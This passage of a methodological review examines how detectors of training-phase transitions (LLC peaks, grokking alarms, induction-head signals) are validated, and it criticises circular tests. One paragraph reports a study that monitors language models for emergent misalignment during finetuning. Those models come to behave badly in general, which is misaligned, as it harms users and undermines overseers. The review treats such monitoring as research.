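Wang and colleagues warn that the true LLC of a transformer is generally unknown, so they cannot guarantee that their estimates are accurate. They have reason to believe that the estimates rank values correctly, for example when one head has a higher LLC than another. Dating a transition by a peak requires ranking checkpoints correctly, since a peak is a checkpoint with a higher value than the checkpoints on either side. If an error that affects all heads grows during training, the estimates could rank the heads correctly at every checkpoint and still put a peak at the wrong step.

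### Boundaries drawn with the curves in view

Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) set their boundaries by judgment in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*. They trained a one-layer transformer with two attention heads to sort lists of ten numbers between 0 and 50. They tracked its loss, its LLC, heat maps of the attention heads' matrices, and circuit rank, which counts independent directions in those matrices.

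The model first learned quickly, while the loss fell and the LLC rose. The loss and the LLC then flattened, and the two heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers. Later the heads copied separate ranges, and the LLC fell. When the numbers in the lists were closer together, there was a fourth stage in which one head copied all the numbers and the other partly suppressed the copying.

Urdshals and Urdshals placed boundaries where they saw some combination of a change of slope, a turning point and a visible change in the heat maps. They point out that the approach of Hoogland and colleagues would give a different list of stages. If they had used only the high and low points of the curves, without the heat maps, they would not have defined the stage with overlapping heads. The two approaches also differ on long flat stretches, which one treats as a stage and the other as a boundary between stages.

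Their choice affects which later findings count as evidence. They put the start of the copy-suppression stage at the LLC minimum, so a detector that looks for LLC minima would date that stage perfectly by definition. But they can show without any boundary that separate ranges go with a lower LLC than overlapping ones. The heat maps show which arrangement a checkpoint has, so anyone can compare the LLC of checkpoints well inside each stage.

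The measures can also disagree. In a version of the model without layer normalization, circuit rank fell considerably while accuracy was still only 20%, and the LLC began to fall only later, when the heads divided up the numbers. Someone relying mainly on circuit rank might have dated the change much earlier. When researchers place a boundary by eye from several curves, readers cannot tell how much weight each curve had, so they cannot calculate how much the boundary favors any one of them.

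### A transition defined by one statistic

*Phase Transition Frequency as a Training-Time Predictor of Test Accuracy in ResNets* (Jithendrakumar, 2026) defines a transition as whatever its detector flags. The study covers 75 runs in which ResNets, a family of image-recognition networks, were trained on one set of images after learning another. Every five epochs, it measures class separability, the share of variation in a layer's activations that lies between image classes rather than within them. It counts a transition whenever this share changes by more than 5% of its starting value in any of four monitored layers.

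The detector's timing error is zero by construction. It also has no false alarms, because any change above 5% counts as a transition. Jithendrakumar chose class separability over two other signals because it was the most sensitive to "reorganisation events", but the study does not define these events independently of the signals. Without such a definition, we cannot distinguish a signal that is sensitive to real changes from one that simply moves more.

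The rule also records a transition at almost every check in the deeper networks. Each run lasted 50 epochs, which allowed about ten chances to record a transition. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the deepest network averaged 8.7 transitions, while the shallowest averaged 0.7. A change at nearly every check may be steady drift of more than 5% per interval; it is not a comparatively fast change between two slower periods.

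Part of the difference could come from the networks' initial separability. If it is 0.02, a change of just over 0.001 counts as a transition, but if it is 0.5, the change has to exceed 0.025.

Jithendrakumar's main question was whether the number of transitions predicts test accuracy. Runs with more transitions tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.84 on CIFAR-10 and −0.87 on the related dataset CIFAR-100. This result isn't circular, because test accuracy is not part of the definition of a transition. But most of the correlation reflects differences between the three networks. After Jithendrakumar controlled for which network each run used, the correlations were 0.04 and −0.26, and neither was statistically significant. Even if the count did predict accuracy, that wouldn't show that the transitions it counts are real.

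Jithendrakumar did not test other thresholds or keep the data needed to do so later. As a partial check, the study reports that rank correlations give similar results, but this rules out a problem with thresholds only if changing the threshold keeps the runs in the same order, which it might not. For example, if one run has three changes of 6% and another has two changes of 20%, the first run has more transitions with a 5% threshold. With a 10% threshold, the first has none and the second still has two.

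### A detector that fails on an easy test

Circular tests can still be useful when the detector fails them. *Tracking Training Phases in Compositional Learning with Task-Agnostic Measures* (2026) compares 53 measures, including the LLC, that don't depend on knowing how a network solves its task. The networks learned modular addition or a new multilingual version of it. The researchers could control how much consecutive transitions overlapped by changing the amount of training data for each language.

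They fitted a hidden Markov model to turn each measure into a series of phases. The model assumes that training passes through a small number of hidden states and that a run can switch states between checkpoints. Within each state, the measure follows a bell curve around a typical value. The fitted model assigns each checkpoint to a state, and a switch between states counts as a detected transition.

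When the transitions overlapped, all 53 measures recovered the phases less well. So did a hidden Markov model fitted directly to validation accuracy. If the reference phases come from accuracy, this is close to testing a detector on its own reference signal, and it should have been the easiest test. Even if they don't, validation accuracy is about as direct a record as we could have of what the networks have learned. The researchers think this failure hints at limits in the hidden Markov approach, so we shouldn't blame the measures alone for the poor results in these runs.

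Suppose a network learns two languages, and its accuracy in each follows a logistic curve with a scale of 500 steps. If the midpoints are at steps 10,000 and 20,000, average accuracy rises to 50%, stays there for thousands of steps and then rises again, so a hidden Markov model can easily find three states. If the midpoints are at steps 10,000 and 11,000, the average follows a single S-shaped curve with no plateau to serve as a middle state. That curve is steepest at step 10,500, where neither language is at its own midpoint.

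In that example, the failure is partly due to averaging, because the average no longer shows two separate rises. A method that assumed the shape of each language's curve might still recover both dates, and one that tracked accuracy in each language separately would do so easily. Fitting the hidden Markov model to each language's accuracy would help show whether the model or the averaging causes the failure.

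Prediction entropy (how uncertain the network is about its answers), the number of main directions in its activations, and the LLC still ranked near the top most consistently. Prediction entropy depends on the same outputs as accuracy, so reference phases based on accuracy would give it an advantage. The LLC's high ranking is more valuable if the phases were set without it, because the ranking would then be independent evidence, which matching changes to the LLC's own boundaries cannot provide.

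## How can a detector be tested without circularity?

The most direct way to avoid circularity is to set the reference date using a signal and data that the detector does not use, and to fix both the dating rule and the detection rule before looking at any results. A detector can pass such a test and still be useless, so other measures are needed.

### Separating the alarm from the date

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* dates the transition by accuracy on test examples, while its detector uses only training batches. The detector updates the weights on one batch and then another, then returns to the original weights and repeats the updates with the batches in the opposite order. The order makes no difference where the loss surface doesn't curve. The alarm goes off when the distance between the two results, adjusted for the size of the updates, exceeds both ten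 times its starting value and a fixed minimum.

The alarm came before generalization in all 15 runs that learned to track nested brackets, and in 11 of the 12 that learned to turn commands into actions. The paper reports the second figure as 11 of 11, which leaves out the one run with no alarm before the transition. At slow learning rates, the lead was 90% to 97% of the time to generalization. An alarm that early could be responding to something that happens near the start of every run, and a separate reference date can't rule this out.

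Using separate measurements for the alarm and the reference date also achieves little if both are meant to mark the same event. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) studies language models that start to behave badly in general after training on a narrow set of bad examples. The alarm goes off when the predicted level of misalignment reaches 6%, and the reference date is when the observed level reaches 6%, so a perfect prediction would have a lead of zero. In the 24 runs where both levels reached 6%, the alarm was early in 4, simultaneous in 16 and late in 4. The prediction tracks the observed level well, but this design can't show that it gives advance warning.

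Fixing the rules before the test matters because researchers usually try many detectors, and some may pass by luck. Mehendale and Chopra tried 63 combinations in search of a detector that needs no labels, and one worked. If each had a 5% chance of passing by luck, we would expect about three to pass. Howe's label-free detector had a lead of 34,200 steps in an initial validation, but it failed on fresh runs under rules fixed beforehand. It raised false alarms, and in individual runs it mostly responded to the experimental intervention instead of the transition.

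### Runs in which the transition never happens

Howe distinguishes three kinds of negative run. Some networks would make the transition with more training, so an alarm may be justified even though the run counts as negative. Others have settled on the wrong solution. In the third kind, the researcher blocks the ability, for example by removing the training data that teaches it. Blocked runs are the most useful because we know in advance that no transition will occur.

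Showing that false alarms are rare takes many negative runs. If a detector raises no alarms in 10 negative runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. With 33 such runs the limit is about 9%, and getting it below 5% takes 59.

Researchers also have to set the alarm threshold on one set of runs and count false alarms on another. In *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, Wang (2026) simulated a detector that combines 12 signals and set its thresholds so that two calibration runs produced no alarms. The detector then raised an alarm on 98.5% of new simulated runs in which nothing happened. Two runs are too few to show how much healthy runs vary, and each extra signal adds another chance of a false alarm.

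*Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) sets its alarm thresholds on separate control runs. It then counts timely alarms in 26 runs where the network's representations got worse, and alarms in 13 runs where they didn't. After a change of procedure, one signal gave more timely alarms in networks with a wide output module, but it also went off in most of the runs where those networks had no decline. If the study had counted only timely alarms, the change would have looked like an improvement.

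### A mechanism as detector, with behavior setting the date

Howe's experiment on induction heads combines these remedies. To find the right token to copy, an induction head depends on an earlier head that attends to the previous token and records what it was. Howe used this previous-token head as the detector and copying as the event.

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds. The training text came from an artificial language with simple rules about which token follows which, and stretches of it often repeated. The event to be detected was the 2-nat advantage on repeated text described earlier. The detector raised an alarm when the previous-token score, which measures attention to the preceding token, reached 0.10 in the first layer. The detector therefore tracked an attention pattern inside the network, while the event was dated by the whole network's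 predictions on repeated text, and neither measure is calculated from the other.

The networks began to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Networks whose alarms came earlier also copied earlier, with a rank correlation of .977, and the median lead was 975 steps, about 15% of the time to the event. A rule based on training loss achieved the same correlation, but its median lead was only 50 steps, even though Howe chose the best loss threshold with hindsight. The loss probably falls because the network has begun to copy, in which case the rule detects the event while it is happening. A high correlation therefore can't show that a detector gives early warning, and Howe recommends always reporting it with the lead.

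Howe then used 15 of the runs to develop a forecast that the event would come 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. The forecast was right in all 15 other runs.

Fifteen more networks could not learn to copy. Ten were trained without repeated text, and five had only one layer, which is too few for an induction circuit. The alarm did not go off for any of them. Howe had expected false alarms in the first ten and was wrong, because in such a simple language a previous-token head is of little use unless text repeats.

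To make the test harder, Howe built a language in which the next token depended partly on the token before the current one, so a previous-token head was useful even when nothing repeated. The alarm went off in all 10 blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400. The previous-token head had formed in these runs, but they could never develop the ability it was supposed to signal.

Howe repaired the alarm by also requiring a behavioral sign of gradual improvement at the same evaluation. The combined alarm raised no false alarms on the 10 blocked runs in either language. In the harder language, it ranked the 10 successful runs perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. But it lacks some of the independence that made the first result convincing, because behavior now helps trigger the alarm and also sets the transition date. An oddity in the evaluation text could therefore move both. A lead of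 1,900 steps is too long for such an oddity to be the whole explanation, but the perfect ranking deserves less weight than the .977 from the simpler alarm.

Howe also ran three tests on new configurations, with the forecasting rule fixed and published before training began.

| What changed | Rule | Events inside the forecast | False alarms on blocked runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider network, less repetition | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
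| Different artificial language | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New learning rate | 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step | 5 of 5 | None |

The rule differs in the last row because Howe had found that the fixed delay fails when training speeds up or slows down. Halving the learning rate made the delay 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. But across 80 runs, the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the time to the event (median 84%).

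The proportional rule transfers better than the fixed rule but is much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, it forecasts an event between steps 6,105 and 7,480. That interval is 1,375 steps wide, compared with 300 under the fixed rule. All 30 events in the original experiment fell within 1,750 steps of each other, so in that configuration the proportional rule adds little to knowing when networks usually learn to copy. It is more useful after a change in learning rate, which shifts the usual range.

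The experiment covers only small networks and a single ability, and the method depends on knowing which mechanism comes first, which nobody knows for most abilities. The experiment also doesn't test how accurately a score of 0.10 dates the previous-token head itself, since the reference date was for copying.

### A lead that depends on which alarms count

*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, by Wang, Ying and Kanamori, also separates the alarm from the date, but its result is much weaker. For each stretch of training, the detector fits a linear rule to the changing probabilities of the right answers on the 100 training examples mentioned earlier. The alarm goes off when the rule's error is more than ten times its baseline in two consecutive stretches. The reference date is when test accuracy crosses 99%.

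The main test used five runs that grokked and 12 that didn't. The alarm came before the date in four of the five, but it also went off in six of the 12 others. With so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could be from 21% to 79%. On another set of seeds, the same rule raised no alarms in 16 runs, five of which grokked. Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem. If a single reading above five times the baseline triggers the alarm, the detector catches all five grokking runs in the main test but also raises false alarms in 11 of the 12 others. At 20 times the baseline, it catches two of the five and still has three false alarms.

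The median lead of 1,068 steps covers only the four alarms that came in time. Including the late alarm in the fifth run lowers it to 574. The paper also gives 95% intervals for these medians, found by resampling the runs. With so few runs, the ends of each interval are the smallest and largest leads, so we can work out all five leads from the medians and intervals: −226, 142, 574, 1,562 and 2,426 steps.

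If the paper had used a lower accuracy threshold, every lead would be shorter by the number of steps between crossing that threshold and crossing the original one. The paper doesn't give this gap, so the table shows results for three possible values, each applied to every run.

| How much earlier the date is | Alarms in time | Median lead of those in time | Median lead of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
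| 0 steps (99% accuracy) | 4 of 5 | 1,068 | 574 |
| 250 steps | 3 of 5 | 1,312 | 324 |
| 500 steps | 3 of 5 | 1,062 | 74 |
| 1,000 steps | 2 of 5 | 994 | −426 |

The median lead for timely alarms rises at first and hardly falls overall, because the shortest leads turn negative and drop out. Someone who reports only that median could move the date 1,000 steps earlier without making the detector look much worse, although it would miss three of the five transitions. The median lead for all five alarms clearly falls.

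A long lead is also easy to get. In the paper's main set of runs, the networks that grokked reached 99% accuracy at step 3,398 on average. An alarm that always went off at step 1,000 would have led by about 2,400 steps on average, but it would also have gone off in every run that never grokked. Detectors should have to beat a fixed-step alarm.

### Holding part of the circuit fixed

Besides watching the transition, researchers can change what the network still has to learn and check whether the detector responds as it should. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) made such a change by clamping, which means overwriting some of the network's activations throughout training with the values a finished component would produce.

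Each training sequence contained two labeled images of handwritten characters, followed by another image of one of the two characters. The network had to give the matching label. The labels were random in every sequence, so the network couldn't memorize them. Accuracy first stalled at 50%, while the network guessed between the two labels, and then the loss dropped as induction heads formed. Singh and colleagues clamped different parts of the circuit to see what remained of this drop.

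| Parts clamped from the start | Left to learn | What happened to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | The whole circuit | A plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole first layer | Finding the match, copying the label | A sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label | The first layer, finding the match | A short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
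| The first layer and copying the label | Finding the match | A smoother, more exponential fall |
| The first layer and finding the match | Copying the label | A smooth, exponential fall |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the abrupt change comes from three parts that each learn smoothly on their own but depend on one another's progress. In the second row, attention to the previous token is already perfect at the start, so a detector that measures only that attention would go off at step 0, long before the transition. This matches Howe's finding in the harder language, where the previous-token head was useful for something else.

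Changing the training data provides further tests. Using more characters slowed matching but not copying, while using more labels slowed copying but not matching. Both changes delayed the transition. A detector that supposedly tracks matching should therefore respond later when there are more characters, but it shouldn't be delayed along with the transition when there are more labels.

Clamping shows which parts the transition depends on, but not when those parts form in an ordinary run. A simplified version of a model that Singh and colleagues use shows the difference. Three numbers, a, b and c, stand for the three parts. Each starts at 0.01, and gradient descent minimizes (1 − abc)²/2, which is smallest when the product abc is 1.

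| Fixed at 1 from the start | Time until the product reaches 0.5 |
|---|---|
| None | 99 |
| c | 4.6 |
| b and c | 0.7 |

With b and c fixed, a reaches 0.5 after 0.7 units of time. In the ordinary run it takes about 98, because a barely grows while b and c are small. The time a part takes to form on its own can therefore be very different from the time it takes in the full network. Clamping may also lead the other parts to learn solutions that they never would in the ordinary network.

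### Controlling when learning can begin

Another option is to control when the network first gets the data it needs. If the training text contains no repetition until step 20,000, the network can't begin to learn from repetition before then. We can therefore call any earlier alarm for that learning false without choosing an accuracy threshold.

Wang tested detectors of damage to a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, by changing its training at a known step. For each of three seeds, Wang trained the model normally for 300 steps and then made four copies. One continued as before, one got a learning rate that was too high, one trained on the same eight examples over and over, and one switched to math problems with a higher learning rate. The copies had the same training up to the switch, so earlier differences can't explain why their signals diverge.

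The damage can't have started before the switch, but the time of the switch doesn't establish when the damage happened. In the first math run, the loss on general text crossed a sensitive threshold 10 steps after the switch but took 220 steps to rise 0.30 nats above the healthy copy's loss. A detector that goes off after 50 steps is therefore late by the first criterion and early by the second, even though both use the same loss curve.

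Wang's combined detector fired within 60 steps of the switch in all nine damaged runs. It fired before the sensitive loss threshold in only one, by 10 steps, and it raised a false alarm in all three healthy copies. Detecting the damage in nine runs out of nine would have looked excellent without the healthy copies and the comparison with loss.

When researchers withhold data to delay a skill, they set an earliest possible date only for the parts of the skill that need that data. Howe's harder language made previous-token heads useful even without repetition, so part of the induction circuit could form before the network saw any repeated text. How long the skill takes to appear after the switch may also depend on how much the network has already built.

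### Three detectors and no true date

Each detector's error can be estimated without a reference date if there are at least three detectors. In *A Method for Estimating the Frequency Stability of an Individual Oscillator*, Gray and Allan developed this method, known as the "three-cornered hat", for atomic clocks, which can only be compared with other clocks.

Suppose three detectors date the same transition in many runs. For each pair, we calculate the difference between their dates in every run and take the standard deviation of these differences. The true date cancels out, as it did in the calculation of apparent error earlier. If the errors are independent, the squared spread for a pair is the sum of the two squared errors:

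s₁₂² = σ₁² + σ₂²

There are three pairs and three unknown errors, so we can solve for each of them. For the first detector,

σ₁² = (s₁₂² + s₁₃² − s₂₃²) / 2

If the spreads are 583 steps for detectors 1 and 2, 762 for 1 and 3, and 860 for 2 and 3, then σ₁² is about (340,000 + 580,000 − 740,000)/2 = 90,000. The first detector's error is therefore about 300 steps. The same calculation gives 500 for the second and 700 for the third.

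Independence is a reasonable assumption for clocks. Gray and Allan point out that if a clock's stability is important enough to measure, someone has probably isolated it well. Detectors that read the same network have no such isolation. Suppose the errors of the first two have a covariance of 80,000, which is a correlation of about 0.53. The spread between them shrinks from 583 to 424 steps, and the method gives the wrong answers:

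| Detector | True error | Estimate if independent | Estimate with the shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 100 |
| 2 | 500 | 500 | 412 |
| 3 | 700 | 700 | 755 |

The two detectors that share an error look more accurate than they are, and the third looks less accurate than it is. *Evaluating two methods of estimating error variances using simulated data sets* (Rieckh and Anthes, 2018) found the same pattern in simulated humidity measurements with known errors. With a correlation of about 0.2 between two of three data sets, the estimated errors were wrong by roughly 10%. At 0.5, the estimate for one of the two correlated data sets was 37% too low.

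If the covariance in our example were above 90,000, the method would give a negative squared error for the first detector, which is impossible. A negative estimate can be a sign that the errors aren't independent, but it can also arise by chance. *Noise Parameter Identification in Ensemble of Atomic Clocks* (2026) notes that versions of the method for more than three clocks have the same problem, and mentions an argument that researchers should accept that clock errors are correlated.

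The method's estimates are very imprecise with the number of runs typical in this field. With 30 runs and independent, normally distributed errors, the estimate of 90,000 has a standard error of about 84,000, so the method could hardly distinguish the first detector from a perfect one. With 500 runs, the standard error falls to about 20,000.

Like any comparison between detectors, this one cannot reveal a lag that all three share, however many runs it includes. *SimpleClock* (2026), which compares three clocks in this way, notes that finding errors common to all three requires an outside reference. For training runs, the closest equivalent to such a reference is a deep linear network, whose exact solution can reveal a shared lag, at least in that network.

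The method also assumes that all three detectors date the same event. In Mehendale and Chopra's one-hidden-layer networks, the gap between generalization and compression had a standard deviation of 3,248 steps. If one detector dated compression and two dated generalization, the method would count that variation as the first detector's error, even if all three were perfectly accurate.

### A checklist for one run

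Suppose a transformer learns addition modulo 97 from 30% of the 9,409 possible pairs, and researchers save a checkpoint every 250 steps. They want to test a detector meant to warn of generalization.

1. Choose the main date to fit the purpose. For a warning, that could be the 10% onset in test accuracy, held for three evaluations.
2. Let the detector read only the 2,823 training pairs, and set the date with the other 6,586.
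3. Choose the detector's settings on other seeds, and write down all the rules before this run begins.
4. Run the detector on networks that can't generalize, including some that form part of the circuit. Report how many runs there were and how many set off the alarm.
5. In extra runs, clamp part of the circuit or delay the data it needs, and check whether the alarm moves as expected.
6. Compare the detector with an alarm at a fixed step and with a simple loss threshold.
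7. Give the lead against each criterion separately, as an interval, and include late alarms and misses.

If the alarm goes off at step 9,750, the last item might look like this, with invented dates:

| Reference date | Steps between which it falls | Alarm at step 9,750 |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted loss halfway down | 9,250 and 9,500 | 250 to 500 steps late |
| Test accuracy, onset | 10,000 and 10,250 | 250 to 500 steps early |
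| Test accuracy, midpoint | 10,750 and 11,000 | 1,000 to 1,250 steps early |
| Test accuracy, 95% | 11,750 and 12,000 | 2,000 to 2,250 steps early |

For the purpose chosen in advance, the lead is 250 to 500 steps, not the 2,000 or more in the last row.
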